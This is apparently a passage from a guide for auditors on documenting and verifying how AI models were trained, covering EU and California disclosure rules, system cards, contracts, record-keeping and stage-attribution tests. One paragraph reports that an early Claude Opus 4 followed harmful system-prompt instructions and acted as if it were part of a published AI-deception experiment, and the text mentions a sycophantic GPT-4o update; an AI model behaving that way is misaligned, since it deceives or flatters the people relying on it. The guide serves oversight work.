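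A builder that fine-tunes a model can become the supplier of the modified version, and its duties then cover only the modification. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The two invented builders, fine-tuning on 40,000 messages and 25,000 credit files, would use far less than that.

### The public summary of training content

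The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the AI Office's template for the public summary a "common minimal baseline". The template has sections for public datasets, private datasets, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and other sources, followed by questions about copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The supplier has to name its large public datasets and list the web domains that provided the most content. A hospital's auditor could look through those domains for medical publishers, and a bank's auditor could look for personal-finance forums.

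The template's main purpose is to help people enforce their rights, for example if they own copyright in the training data. It groups data by source and not by training stage, so a reader usually can't tell whether the supplier used a source for pretraining or alignment training. The ranges for data size are also too wide to be very useful. The top range starts at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit. Maynard, who compared 11 models on a personal blog, found that this range included Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and an open model with only three billion parameters.

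Suppliers were slow to use the template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized OpenAI, Google and Mistral for still publishing only brief descriptions of their data in late 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five documents to assess by January 2026, none of them from the best-known suppliers. It scored each document on up to 242 points, such as whether a field was complete and easy to understand. The document for Apertus, an open Swiss model, did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness.

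A data summary for Microsoft's Phi-4 got the lowest grades, a D and an F, although Microsoft had not labelled it as its official summary under the Act. Microsoft had answered a question about whether it trained the model on public data by writing that it follows the laws on personal information. These grades measure how well a supplier filled in the form. Bria AI got good grades partly because it reported using only licensed data, and the template requires few details about such data.

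The threat of enforcement seems to have helped. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* describes the situation in August 2026, and the lab has since found 80 summaries, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. The AI Office is reportedly investigating whether suppliers have complied. Coverage was uneven even within OpenAI, where the lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab also found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources involved in current lawsuits over AI training.

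An auditor may have to search for the right document, because the Act doesn't specify one place to publish it. OpenAI lists its summaries on a help page about the Act. The summaries vary in quality, and the general information in the one for GPT-5.5 scored only 47.5 out of 100 for clarity, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026).

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) illustrates a more basic problem. OpenAI usefully states in it that the model is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier one, but also says that the information about data applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". A builder that moves to a later release therefore can't use the summary to find out what extra training that release received. If OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' ratings, as it did before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the summary could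 stay the same.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The law applies to systems offered to the public in California and released or substantially modified since January 2022. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, how the developer cleaned them and when it collected them. It must also state whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the datasets.

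Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification, so a builder may have to post a summary too. But the law's definition of the public excludes a hospital's medical staff, so a tool used only by a hospital's doctors is probably exempt. The supplier's own model would still be covered if the public can use it, such as through a chatbot.

xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and violate its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The judge accepted that details of a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown anything distinctive about its own data. An auditor should check for later rulings before relying on the law.

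The first disclosures from large suppliers were mostly short and tended to describe categories of data, such as public web pages and licensed material, without naming many datasets. An auditor can check the EU summary against them for contradictions, but is unlikely to learn much about a particular stage. The law covers a dataset of preferences, but a developer can easily leave out the reward signals it used to score answers, because they are not data.

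### How suppliers compare

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest comparison of what suppliers disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each about the company or its flagship model. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build the model, including data, computing power and training stages. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and what happens afterwards.

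Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects reports on 13 companies, so an auditor can look up a supplier's answers. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

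The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall is probably due to changes in the index, which had 55 new indicators and stricter versions of some old ones. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power it had used.

Companies scored lowest on the properties of training data, such as its size, languages and subjects, earning only 15% of the available points. They earned 25% on usage data, 26% on computing power and 31% on how they acquired their data. Only about half disclosed their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions.

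No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate the model. This should worry a hospital choosing a model partly for its score on MedQA or another medical exam. If the questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and the score would be a poor guide to how it handles a new patient.

The index measures whether a company disclosed something, but even a detailed statement can be wrong. It also covers models from the first half of 2025, all of which have successors. It is now most useful for judging which suppliers are likely to answer questions. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers, perhaps because business customers ask for this information and take on some of the risk.

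### Reading a system card

A system card is a developer's description of a model's training, tests, limits and intended uses. It usually contains more about the model's behaviour than the EU summary. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is a good example because Wan and colleagues scored the same model family. Anthropic has released several models since, so an auditor should read the card for the exact version used in the product.

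| Stage | What an auditor can learn | What an auditor can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The data came from the public web up to March 2025, third parties, contractors, users who had opted in, and Anthropic itself. Anthropic removed duplicates and filtered the data. | The names and sizes of the datasets, the share of medical or financial text, and whether common medical exam questions were included |
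| Mid-training and fine-tuning | Anthropic trained the model further after pretraining, and some of the data came from paid contractors. | How many separate runs there were, what each contained, and whether any examples covered triage or credit |
| Alignment training | Anthropic used human feedback, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles, and training in chosen character traits. | Who judged the answers, what instructions they had, and how much each reward signal counted |
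| Testing | Anthropic tested for bias, deception, dangerous capabilities and resistance to misuse, and reported some results from early checkpoints. | How the model would sort patients' messages or explain a refused loan |

Wan and colleagues judged the training information more harshly. Anthropic earned at most 3 of the 34 points for resources used to build the model, and 3 were for how it acquired data, so it earned none for disclosing its training stages or their objectives. Anthropic did name its methods, but this evidently did not meet their standard.

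The most valuable passages for an auditor describe what went wrong. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 were too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt, and Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out a fine-tuning dataset meant to discourage this. It also reported that transcripts from a published experiment on AI deception had got into the pretraining data, and that an early version sometimes behaved as if it were part of that experiment. Anthropic used further training to reduce both problems.

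These accounts link a behaviour to the stage that probably caused it and to a repair, which is what an auditor wants for every serious fault. They also suggest specific tests. For example, an auditor of the bank assistant could write a system prompt telling it to leave out any reason that might lead to a complaint, then check whether it obeys. But Anthropic chose which faults to describe, and a card with no such accounts could mean either that training went smoothly or that the supplier didn't disclose the faults.

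### What a fully open model adds

A supplier can release a model's weights without releasing the record of its training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI calls for. Apertus and Olmo 3 go much further, with published weights, training data and code. Olmo 3 also comes with checkpoints from each stage.

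If the hospital assistant ran on Olmo 3 and gave outdated advice about one drug, the auditor could search the pretraining text for the claim. The auditor could also give the message "chest feels funny since last nite" to the checkpoints from before and after each of the developers' later training stages. The pairs of answers used in preference training would be available to read too. Only Anthropic could do any of this with Claude Opus 4.

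Even a fully open record can be incomplete. An auditor can trace the K2 Team's machine-written text back only to the models that wrote it, unless those models are open too. Searching trillions of tokens also takes skill and computing power that a hospital may not have. Olmo 3 and Apertus are also smaller than the leading commercial models, and a builder shouldn't choose a model that sorts messages badly just because its history is easy to inspect.

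An open model makes the most sense when several models pass the same validation tests, or when the builder expects to investigate and fix faults itself. Studying Olmo 3 can help an auditor decide what to ask Anthropic or OpenAI, but it is not evidence of what those companies did.

### Why suppliers withhold information

Suppliers regard their choice of data and training methods as a competitive advantage. This is plausible, because a rival that knew which data worked best could save a lot of money on failed experiments. Yet IBM earned every available point for disclosing how it built its model, including a cost estimate of $10 million, and it still sells AI to businesses. IBM may have less to lose than a company at the frontier, but its example shows that a supplier can stay in business without complete secrecy.

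Copyright is probably a stronger reason for secrecy. Wan and colleagues point out that lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one of them. A supplier that names a dataset may give future plaintiffs evidence. This risk does not justify the secrecy, since one purpose of the EU summary is to let copyright owners enforce their rights. Copyright also matters less for alignment training, where an auditor mostly wants to know what the supplier rewarded and who judged the answers.

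Security is a better reason for withholding some details. An attacker who knew exactly how a filter worked could try to evade it, and one who knew which websites a supplier was about to crawl could plant false text there. A general description carries much less risk. Eight of the 13 companies in the index disclose how they protect their weights from theft. These include Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

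These reasons justify keeping the record confidential more than they justify refusing to share it at all. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* criticises the Code because signatories don't have to publish their documentation. Public access would help researchers, but a hospital or bank needs less than that. An independent assessor can inspect the record under a confidentiality agreement and answer the auditor's questions without the supplier's rivals seeing it.

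### What to ask for in a contract

Of these routes, only a contract can be tailored to the product. The hospital or bank usually signs with the builder, so the contract should require the builder to ask the supplier the same questions and pass on the answers. Banks have an extra reason to include this requirement, because US guidance on vendor models encourages them to understand how a product was developed but gives them no right to the records.

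A large bank can require suppliers to answer its questions before they can bid for its business, but a small builder using a standard online account will probably have to accept the supplier's terms. If the supplier's answers are poor, the builder may have to limit what its product does.

The contract can require the supplier to keep the important records and let an independent assessor inspect them, without requiring it to hand over its pretraining data. One commenter in NTIA's *AI System Documentation* proposed keeping at least enough information to retrain the model, including the dataset. That rule is reasonable for the builder's own fine-tuning, but large commercial suppliers are unlikely to hand over their pretraining data, and few hospitals could use it.

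The supplier should date its answers and name the exact model version. It should also distinguish between "we didn't do this", "we don't know" and "we won't disclose this". Blankvoort and colleagues recommend something similar for the EU summary, because a blank field could mean any of the three. Even complete answers still need to be checked.

The last column below contains fallback requests, which reveal less of the supplier's confidential information.

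| Stage | Questions for the supplier | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the model | Which exact version are we using? Did you adapt it from another model, merge it with one, or train it on another model's output? | A signed statement naming the version and any outside model |
| Pretraining | Which medical or financial sources did you use, and from which countries and years? Did you remove the questions from the tests whose scores you report? | A search of the data by the supplier for the auditor's list of false claims and test questions, with the number of matches |
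| Mid-training | What training did you run between pretraining and fine-tuning, and what was it meant to improve? | A list of all training runs in order, with the purpose of each |
| Fine-tuning | Did people or models write the answers? Who checked answers about health, debt or credit? | A random sample for an independent assessor to review |
| Alignment training | What raised or lowered an answer's score? Did users' ratings count? Who compared the answers, and with what instructions? | A list of reward signals without their weights, and sycophancy results from before and after the stage |
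| Preparation for release | Did you merge or compress the model after the final tests? | Confirmation that the version you tested is the version you provide |
| Outside the weights | Which system prompts and filters do you add, and can the builder turn them off? | A dated notice whenever one changes |
| Saved checkpoints | Which checkpoints do you keep, for how long, and who can test them? | The answers that each saved checkpoint gives to the auditor's questions, with the supplier running the test |

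## Recording the stages run in-house and checking that the record is true

A builder should be able to answer all of those questions about its own training, because it chose the data and started the runs. The answers are easy to write down on the day of a run but hard to reconstruct a year later, when the dataset may have changed and the engineer may have left. A good record lets someone outside the team repeat each run, or test the model as it was before and after the run.

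### What to write down

Every training run needs its own entry with the fields below. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. Hyperparameters are the settings the builder chooses for a run, such as how many times the model goes through the data and how far each step moves the weights.

| Field | What to record | Usual place |
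|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Name, exact version and hash | Bill of materials |
| Datasets | Version, hash, source and dates of each | Datasheet, linked from the bill of materials |
| Permission | The consent, contract or licence that allows training on the data | Datasheet |
| Filtering | What the builder removed or changed, how much, and the script it used | Datasheet |
| Labellers | Who wrote or judged the answers, their qualifications and their exact instructions | Datasheet |
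| Preference data | Each prompt, both answers, the winner, and the model or person that wrote them | A separate datasheet |
| Reward model or signals | What raised or lowered a score, how much each signal counted, and the hash of any model that did the scoring | No standard place |
| Hyperparameters and code | All settings, the random seed and the version of the code | Bill of materials or training log |
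| Saved checkpoints | Step number, hash and location of each, plus the optimiser logs needed for stage attribution | Training log |
| Tests | Results of the same tests before and after the run | Model card |
| Approval | Who approved the release, when, on what evidence and with what conditions | Release file |

A builder that fine-tunes through a supplier's online service, as Shifa and colleagues did with GPT-4o, never holds the weights, so it can't hash them. It should record the dated model name and the job number, and ask how long the supplier will keep the starting model available. Once the supplier retires that model, nobody outside the supplier can repeat the run.

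### Datasheets, model cards and bills of materials

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018. A datasheet is a set of questions about why someone made a dataset, where the data came from, who labelled it and what others may use it for. It suits the 25,000 credit files well. A model card describes the finished model, so test results fit naturally there, but it is usually a poor place to record the history of each run.

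A bill of materials is an inventory that software can read. In CycloneDX, one of the two main formats, a builder can name the model's "ancestors", list its datasets and attach a model card, as CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* explains. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made CycloneDX 1.7 a formal standard. The other format, SPDX, is a Linux Foundation project. Its AI profile has a field for hyperparameters, and SPDX has separate links for the data a model was "trainedOn" and "testedOn", so a builder can state, in a form software can check, that the two don't overlap.

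Both formats leave most of these fields optional. The AI profile's own conformance rules, given on SPDX's specification page *AI*, require only two statements about each AI package, both on its licence, so a builder could meet them without naming any dataset. In *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, Bennet (2026) describes how version 3.1 will revise the AI and dataset profiles, partly to record more about provenance and to help with the EU AI Act. That version was still a release candidate in January 2026, so an auditor should ask which version the builder used.

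Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, show that a valid AI bill of materials can contain little information. They ran an automatic generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Every required field was filled, but the fields an auditor would care about, such as limitations and meaningful descriptions, were often weak or missing. The generator can only collect what the publisher has already written, and Erfan and colleagues checked whether fields were filled, not whether the contents were true. An auditor should therefore treat a bill of materials as an index to the evidence and ask for the documents behind it.

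### A sample record

The record below is for the invented bank assistant. All its figures are also invented, and the hashes are shortened. In this example, the builder could download the supplier's weights.

| Field | Fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Supplier's model, version 2.1, hash 7c1e…90ab | Fine-tuned model, step 1,500, hash e4d0…17f2 |
| Data | Credit files, version 4: 25,000 files from 2022–2025, hash 1b77…d20c | Draft pairs, version 2: 5,000 pairs written by the fine-tuned model, hash a95f…3e61 |
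| Permission | Data agreement with the bank, clause 7; files of 212 applicants who objected removed | Same agreement and removals |
| Filtering | Removed 1,322 duplicates and 618 files without saved scoring factors | Removed 310 pairs on which reviewers disagreed |
| Labellers | 61 credit officers, using the bank's 2021 letter manual (attached) | 9 compliance staff, two per pair, using instructions version 3 (attached) |
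| What training rewarded | Reproducing the officer's reasons | Making the chosen draft more likely; no reward model, no user ratings |
| Settings | 3 passes, batches of 50, learning rate 0.00001, seed 11 | 1 pass, batches of 50, learning rate 0.0000005, seed 11 |
| Saved checkpoints | Steps 500, 1,000 and 1,500 | Steps 50 and 100 |
| Letters that match the scoring model's main factors (1,000 unseen files) | 71% before, 83% after | 83% before, 82% after |
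| Refusals to disguise a decision based on nationality (200 requests) | 96% before, 64% after | 64% before, 91% after |
| Final checkpoint | Hash e4d0…17f2 | Hash 52b9…c3d8 |
| Approval | Head of development, 3 March 2026, for further training only | Bank's model reviewer, 20 March 2026, if an officer reads every letter |

The final hash of the first run matches the starting hash of the second. If the hashes differed, someone would have changed the model between the runs, perhaps by merging it with another, and the auditor would need to find out how.

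Testing after each run also showed that fine-tuning badly weakened the model's refusals and that preference training restored most of them. A builder that tested only the supplier's model and the finished product would have seen a fall from 96% to 91% and might have dismissed it as minor. With the full record, an auditor knows that the product's refusals depend heavily on the 5,000 pairs of drafts used in preference training, and that anyone who repeats the fine-tuning must repeat that training too.

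### Two entries that would defeat an audit

The first entry looks thorough:

> Training data: retail credit files, 2022–2025. 25,000 records. Duplicates and applicants' names removed. Stored in credit/training/current.

The word "current" is a problem because the folder's contents can change after training. If someone later deletes 2,000 files that came from a careless branch, the folder will hold a cleaner dataset than the one that trained the model. An auditor who reads it will find nothing wrong and look for the fault elsewhere. Recording a version number and a hash would prevent this. CycloneDX's sample record has the same weakness, and builders copy such samples even though they are only illustrations. It gives the dataset's version as "SNAPSHOT" and includes a web address but no hash.

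The second entry has a number in it, which makes it more persuasive:

> Test result: on 2,000 files kept out of training, the assistant's reasons matched the credit officer's in 94% of cases. Reviewed and approved.

If the officers overused the stock phrase "insufficient income", their habit would appear in both the training files and the 2,000 test files, and a model that copied it perfectly would get an excellent score. The entry would be accurate even though the product gave applicants the wrong reasons. The builder needed to compare the letters with the factors saved from the scoring model, as the sample record does. The entry also left out the name of the person who approved the release and the starting model's result, without which nobody can tell whether training helped.

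### When a builder becomes a supplier in EU law

A builder in the EU also needs to record how much computing power it used, because that can determine its legal duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a foundation model becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

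The guidelines give an approximation for many language models:

computing power ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The result is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations with decimal numbers. Suppose the bank assistant's foundation model has 30 billion parameters and its supplier trained it on 10 trillion tokens.

1. The original training used about 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
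2. A third of that is 6 × 10²³ FLOP.
3. If each credit file averages 2,000 tokens including the reasons, three passes through 25,000 files come to 150 million tokens. Preference training goes through a file twice for each of the 5,000 pairs, once with each draft, which adds 20 million.
4. The builder therefore used about 6 × 30 billion × 170 million = 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

That is about one twenty-thousandth of the threshold. A builder that trains the whole model can usually just compare token counts, because the number of parameters is the same on both sides. This builder would have to train on more than 3.3 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

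If the supplier does not disclose its figure and the builder cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The bank assistant would still be about a thousand times below the lower threshold. For models with systemic risk, the count also includes the computing power used to generate private synthetic data, even answers that the builder discarded. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% but expects companies to write down their assumptions.

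Few builders will cross the threshold, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes those that do as exceptional. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, in a later set of answers, also considers how much control the modifier has over the resulting system.

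The experiments that fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice showed that computing power is a weak guide to how much a product's behaviour has changed. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines state who must update the model's documentation after fine-tuning below the threshold. This seems to leave the original supplier responsible, although it may know nothing about the changes. The separate rules for high-risk systems may still require a builder to describe its fine-tuning. Where they don't, the hospital or bank should put that duty in its contract.

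### What a signature proves

So far the auditor has only the builder's word. A digital signature ties a file's hash to a secret key that the builder holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. Nobody knows a practical way to forge a signature made with a standard modern algorithm, but someone who stole the key could sign anything.

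A builder's signature does not prove that a record is true. The builder could also write the whole record a week before the audit and put last year's date on it. It can guard against backdating with little effort by sending the bank a hash of each record on the day the run ends. The bank learns practically nothing about the contents from the hash, but a record rewritten later will not match it.

Erfan and colleagues describe several systems that create the record during training, so no one has to write it afterwards. AIBoMGen produces a signed bill of materials with hashes of the datasets, while AICert uses security features in the hardware to link the training settings and dataset hashes to the resulting model. An auditor relying on this kind of hardware has to trust the chip's maker and the builder's setup, but has much better evidence of which file went into the run. These systems can't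 record runs that finished before they were installed.

### Repeating the run

The most direct way to check a small training run is to repeat it. In its worked examples, the Commission assumes that an H100, a common AI chip, performs 989 trillion operations per second at its peak and runs at half that speed in practice. At that rate, the bank assistant's two training runs would take about 17 chip-hours. Loading data and saving checkpoints would add time, but the cost should still be small compared with the auditor's fees. Since the files contain applicants' personal information, the auditor could watch the builder repeat the run on the builder's own systems.

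The new checkpoint's hash probably won't match the old one, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding slightly. The auditor should repeat the run several times and compare the models' test results. If the original model differs from the repeats by much more than the repeats differ from one another, something is missing from the record. A small undisclosed dataset could still go unnoticed, and few auditors could afford to repeat a supplier's pretraining.

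### Testing whether one model descends from another

A builder might say it trained its own model when it had fine-tuned someone else's. This matters to a bank whose regulator asks about Chinese technology, because the original model could be Chinese. Researchers have developed two main kinds of test to detect whether one model was fine-tuned from another.

One method, from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs (2025)*, compares models by their weights. It measures how widely the weights are spread in four parts of each layer, then compares the pattern across layers. This relies on further training leaving much of the pattern in place. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models (2025)* concludes that such fingerprints are often harder to forge than other kinds but usually require more access to the model. A hospital that rents a model online can't use them because it can't see the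 weights.

The other kind compares outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models (2025)* gives two models the same prompts and counts how often their outputs match. No fixed percentage would prove descent, because heavy fine-tuning can greatly reduce the match between a parent and its descendant. The test therefore checks whether the suspected descendant matches its possible parent significantly more often than it matches unrelated control models. In collections totalling more than 600 models, none larger than 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the descendants the test identified were real, and it found 80–90% of all real descendants. Leading commercial models are far larger, so these figures may not apply to them.

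Two medical models can resemble each other because both were trained on medical text. *Transformers Are Born Biased (2026)* tested this effect by training models with different parents on the same material. Existing fingerprinting methods mostly detected similar subject matter. The paper's method looks for traces of the random numbers a model had before training began, and it identified the true descendant after further training on either children's stories or computer code. An auditor who compares outputs should include other medical or financial models among the controls.

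A builder can also train a fresh model to imitate another model's answers, which is called distillation. *Training Leaves Traces (2026)* counts such imitators as unrelated in its benchmarks because they inherit no weights. That is sensible for a test of weights, but a bank could wrongly conclude from the result that another company's model had no influence on its product. *TokenPrint (2026)* can compare models that share no weights, using 250 runs of each, and is meant to suggest possible relationships for further testing.

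Even a correct result may show only that the bank assistant came from the supplier's family of models. It probably won't distinguish closely related versions, and it doesn't show what training took place between the supplier's model and the assistant. If the weights are available, the starting checkpoint's hash identifies the version much more precisely.

### Testing whether a model trained on particular data

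Suppose an applicant objected to the use of her credit file, and the builder's record shows that the file was removed. An auditor can try to check this from the model's behaviour with a membership inference test. Models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better than similar text they did not train on. In the strongest versions of the test, the auditor trains many reference models, some with the file and some without, and checks which group the builder's model resembles.

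Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest tests on models with up to 1 billion parameters. It did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that the test scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that larger models are even harder to test because they usually train on more data with fewer passes, so each record has less effect on the model.

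In one set of results in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models (2026)*, the best method caught only about 5% of the training records when it was allowed to flag 1% of other records by mistake. The rate was this low even though fine-tuning datasets are small and builders often go through them several times, which might make their records easier to detect. A test with these error rates can't establish whether one applicant's file was used in training.

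The test is more useful for a group of files. For example, with those error rates, it would flag about 26 of 500 files from applicants who objected if the builder had trained on all of them, and about 5 if it had trained on none. The auditor would need to confirm the 5 by testing similar files that the builder certainly did not use, drawn from the same branches and years. Otherwise the test might be detecting a change in how officers write letters.

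A bank that supplies training data could prepare a test of whether the builder used it. Before handing over the files, the bank could invent 200 distinctive ones, include a random half in the delivery and keep the rest secret. If the model later predicts the included half clearly better than the secret half, that is good evidence that the builder trained on the delivery. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence that the builder didn't, because training on a file can leave no detectable trace.

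### Proof of training

The most ambitious proposals would let a company prove how it trained a model. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues suggested that the trainer save regular checkpoints so that a verifier could rerun selected parts of the training between them. Other researchers soon found ways to forge a convincing series of checkpoints with much less computation than honest training requires.

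Newer work uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove the result of a calculation without revealing the secret numbers in it. In *zkLLMPoT (2026)*, the auditor first chooses what to measure. The trainer then commits to a checkpoint, which works much like publishing a hash of the weights. The auditor chooses the test text only after that, so the trainer can't adjust the weights to suit it. The trainer then proves the checkpoint's score on that text. For the operations the method covers, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds on one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second.

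The method proves how a particular checkpoint performs, regardless of the data or procedure that produced it. Despite its name, it does not cover the steps in which training changes the weights. It could still be valuable to a bank with a secretive supplier, because the bank could choose its own test letters and get a trustworthy score without seeing the weights.

| Method | Access needed | Published accuracy | Main failure |
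|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The signed file and the public key | No practical forgery known | The builder can sign a false record |
| Repeating the run | Starting weights, data, code and settings | No general figure | Variation between runs can hide a small omission |
| Descent test on outputs | Answers from both models and from unrelated controls | 90–95% of identified descendants real; 80–90% of real ones found (*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*) | Shared subject matter can look like descent |
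| Descent test on weights | Both models' weights | Correct parent found after further training on two very different kinds of text (*Transformers Are Born Biased*) | Misses distillation |
| Training-data test | The probabilities a model gives to each token, and often many reference models | AUC below 0.7 (Hayes and Shumailov) | Unreliable for single records |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The trainer's cooperation, but not the weights | Speed rather than error rates (*zkLLMPoT*) | Doesn't cover the training itself |

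### Claims that nobody can confirm from outside

For an ordinary training run, with none of the special hardware in place, no current method lets an outsider confirm that:

- the record includes every run, merge and dataset
- the builder never used a particular file
- the labellers had the stated qualifications and followed their instructions
- the people in the data gave valid consent
- a reward signal counted as little as the builder states
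- the builder reported all of its test results, including the bad ones

An auditor with access to the builder's offices and systems can check more of the record. Logs from the labelling software show how long each reviewer spent on a pair of drafts, and nine people who each judged hundreds of pairs in an afternoon can't have read them carefully. Invoices show who employed the reviewers. The bill for computing time is also worth requesting. If the recorded runs needed about 17 chip-hours and the builder paid for 400 that month, the auditor should ask what the rest were for.

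## Testing which stage produced a behaviour

Once the auditor trusts the list of training runs, they can look for the run that produced a given fault. The obvious test is to put the same questions to the checkpoints saved before and after each run. This takes little effort and is often informative, but it can point to the wrong stage, because later training can undo or preserve what an earlier stage did.

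### Comparing checkpoints

Suppose the invented hospital assistant misses 12% of urgent messages by filing them as routine. The auditor gives the earlier checkpoints the same messages, with the same prompt and retrieved documents. The base model (the supplier's model before the builder changed it) misses 10%. The figure rises to 18% after the builder's fine-tuning and falls to 12% after its alignment training (the preference training on clinicians' choices). Fine-tuning seems to have added 8 percentage points and alignment training to have removed 6.

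Researchers often make this kind of comparison with open models. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested four public checkpoints of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The base model failed to recall information from its prompt in 194 of 400 cases. Failures fell to 58 after fine-tuning, 49 after preference training and 48 after reinforcement learning. The paper describes these comparisons as observational, which means they do not isolate the effect of any one training objective.

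The pattern may not hold for another model either. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage narrowed the range of ways in which OLMo 2 might continue a story. In the 7-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning narrowed it by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning narrowed it by only 14.9% and preference training by 25.6%. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on a small model to infer which stage matters in a larger version.

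An auditor can compare two checkpoints to find out when a behaviour appeared, but the comparison doesn't show what the finished model would have been like without the stage between them.

### Skipping a stage

To measure a stage's effect on the final model, the builder can repeat the training without that stage. In this example, the builder would apply alignment training directly to the supplier's model, using the same pairs of answers and the same settings. Suppose the resulting model misses 11% of urgent messages, compared with 12% when fine-tuning is included. The stage effect of fine-tuning is then 1 point. Fine-tuning initially raised the miss rate by 8 points, but alignment training later reversed most of that increase.

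A third calculation, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it divides a joint result among the members of a team. It averages what each member adds over every order in which the team could come together:

1. If fine-tuning joins first, the miss rate goes from 10% to 18%, so fine-tuning adds 8 points.
2. If fine-tuning joins after alignment training, the rate goes from 11% to 12%, so fine-tuning adds 1 point.
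3. The average for fine-tuning is 4.5 points.
4. Alignment training adds 1 point if it joins first (10% to 11%) and removes 6 if it joins second (18% to 12%), so its average is minus 2.5.

These orders are only a way of doing the accounts. The builder never trains a model with alignment first and fine-tuning second.

| Calculation | Question it answers | Fine-tuning | Alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|
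| Comparing checkpoints | How much did the miss rate change during this stage? | +8 | −6 |
| Skipping the stage | How different would the finished assistant be without this stage? | +1 | −6 |
| Shapley value | How could the companies divide the total change between the stages? | +4.5 | −2.5 |

A builder deciding whether to drop the fine-tuning needs the 1-point figure, because dropping it would barely reduce the number of missed messages. The nurses' labels may still be flawed, and the 8-point rise is a better reason to inspect them than the 1-point figure is. The effect is only 1 point as long as alignment training stays as it is. If the builder shortened that training to save money, the miss rate could climb back towards 18%.

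The Shapley figures add up to 2 points, which is how much worse the finished assistant is than the supplier's model, so they are convenient for dividing the decline among the stages. The skipped-stage figures add up to minus 5, which doesn't match any real change in the assistant. However, the Shapley figure of 4.5 points is an average of two comparisons, and no two versions of the assistant differ by that amount. An auditor who reports it should also give both comparisons.

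For the last stage, comparing checkpoints and skipping the stage always give the same answer, because the previous checkpoint is the model without that stage. Skipping an earlier stage requires a new training run. With two stages, one extra model is enough for all three calculations. With four stages, there are 16 possible combinations of stages, and ordinary training produces only five, so the builder would have to train 11 more models to calculate the Shapley values.

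#### Choosing what to compare with

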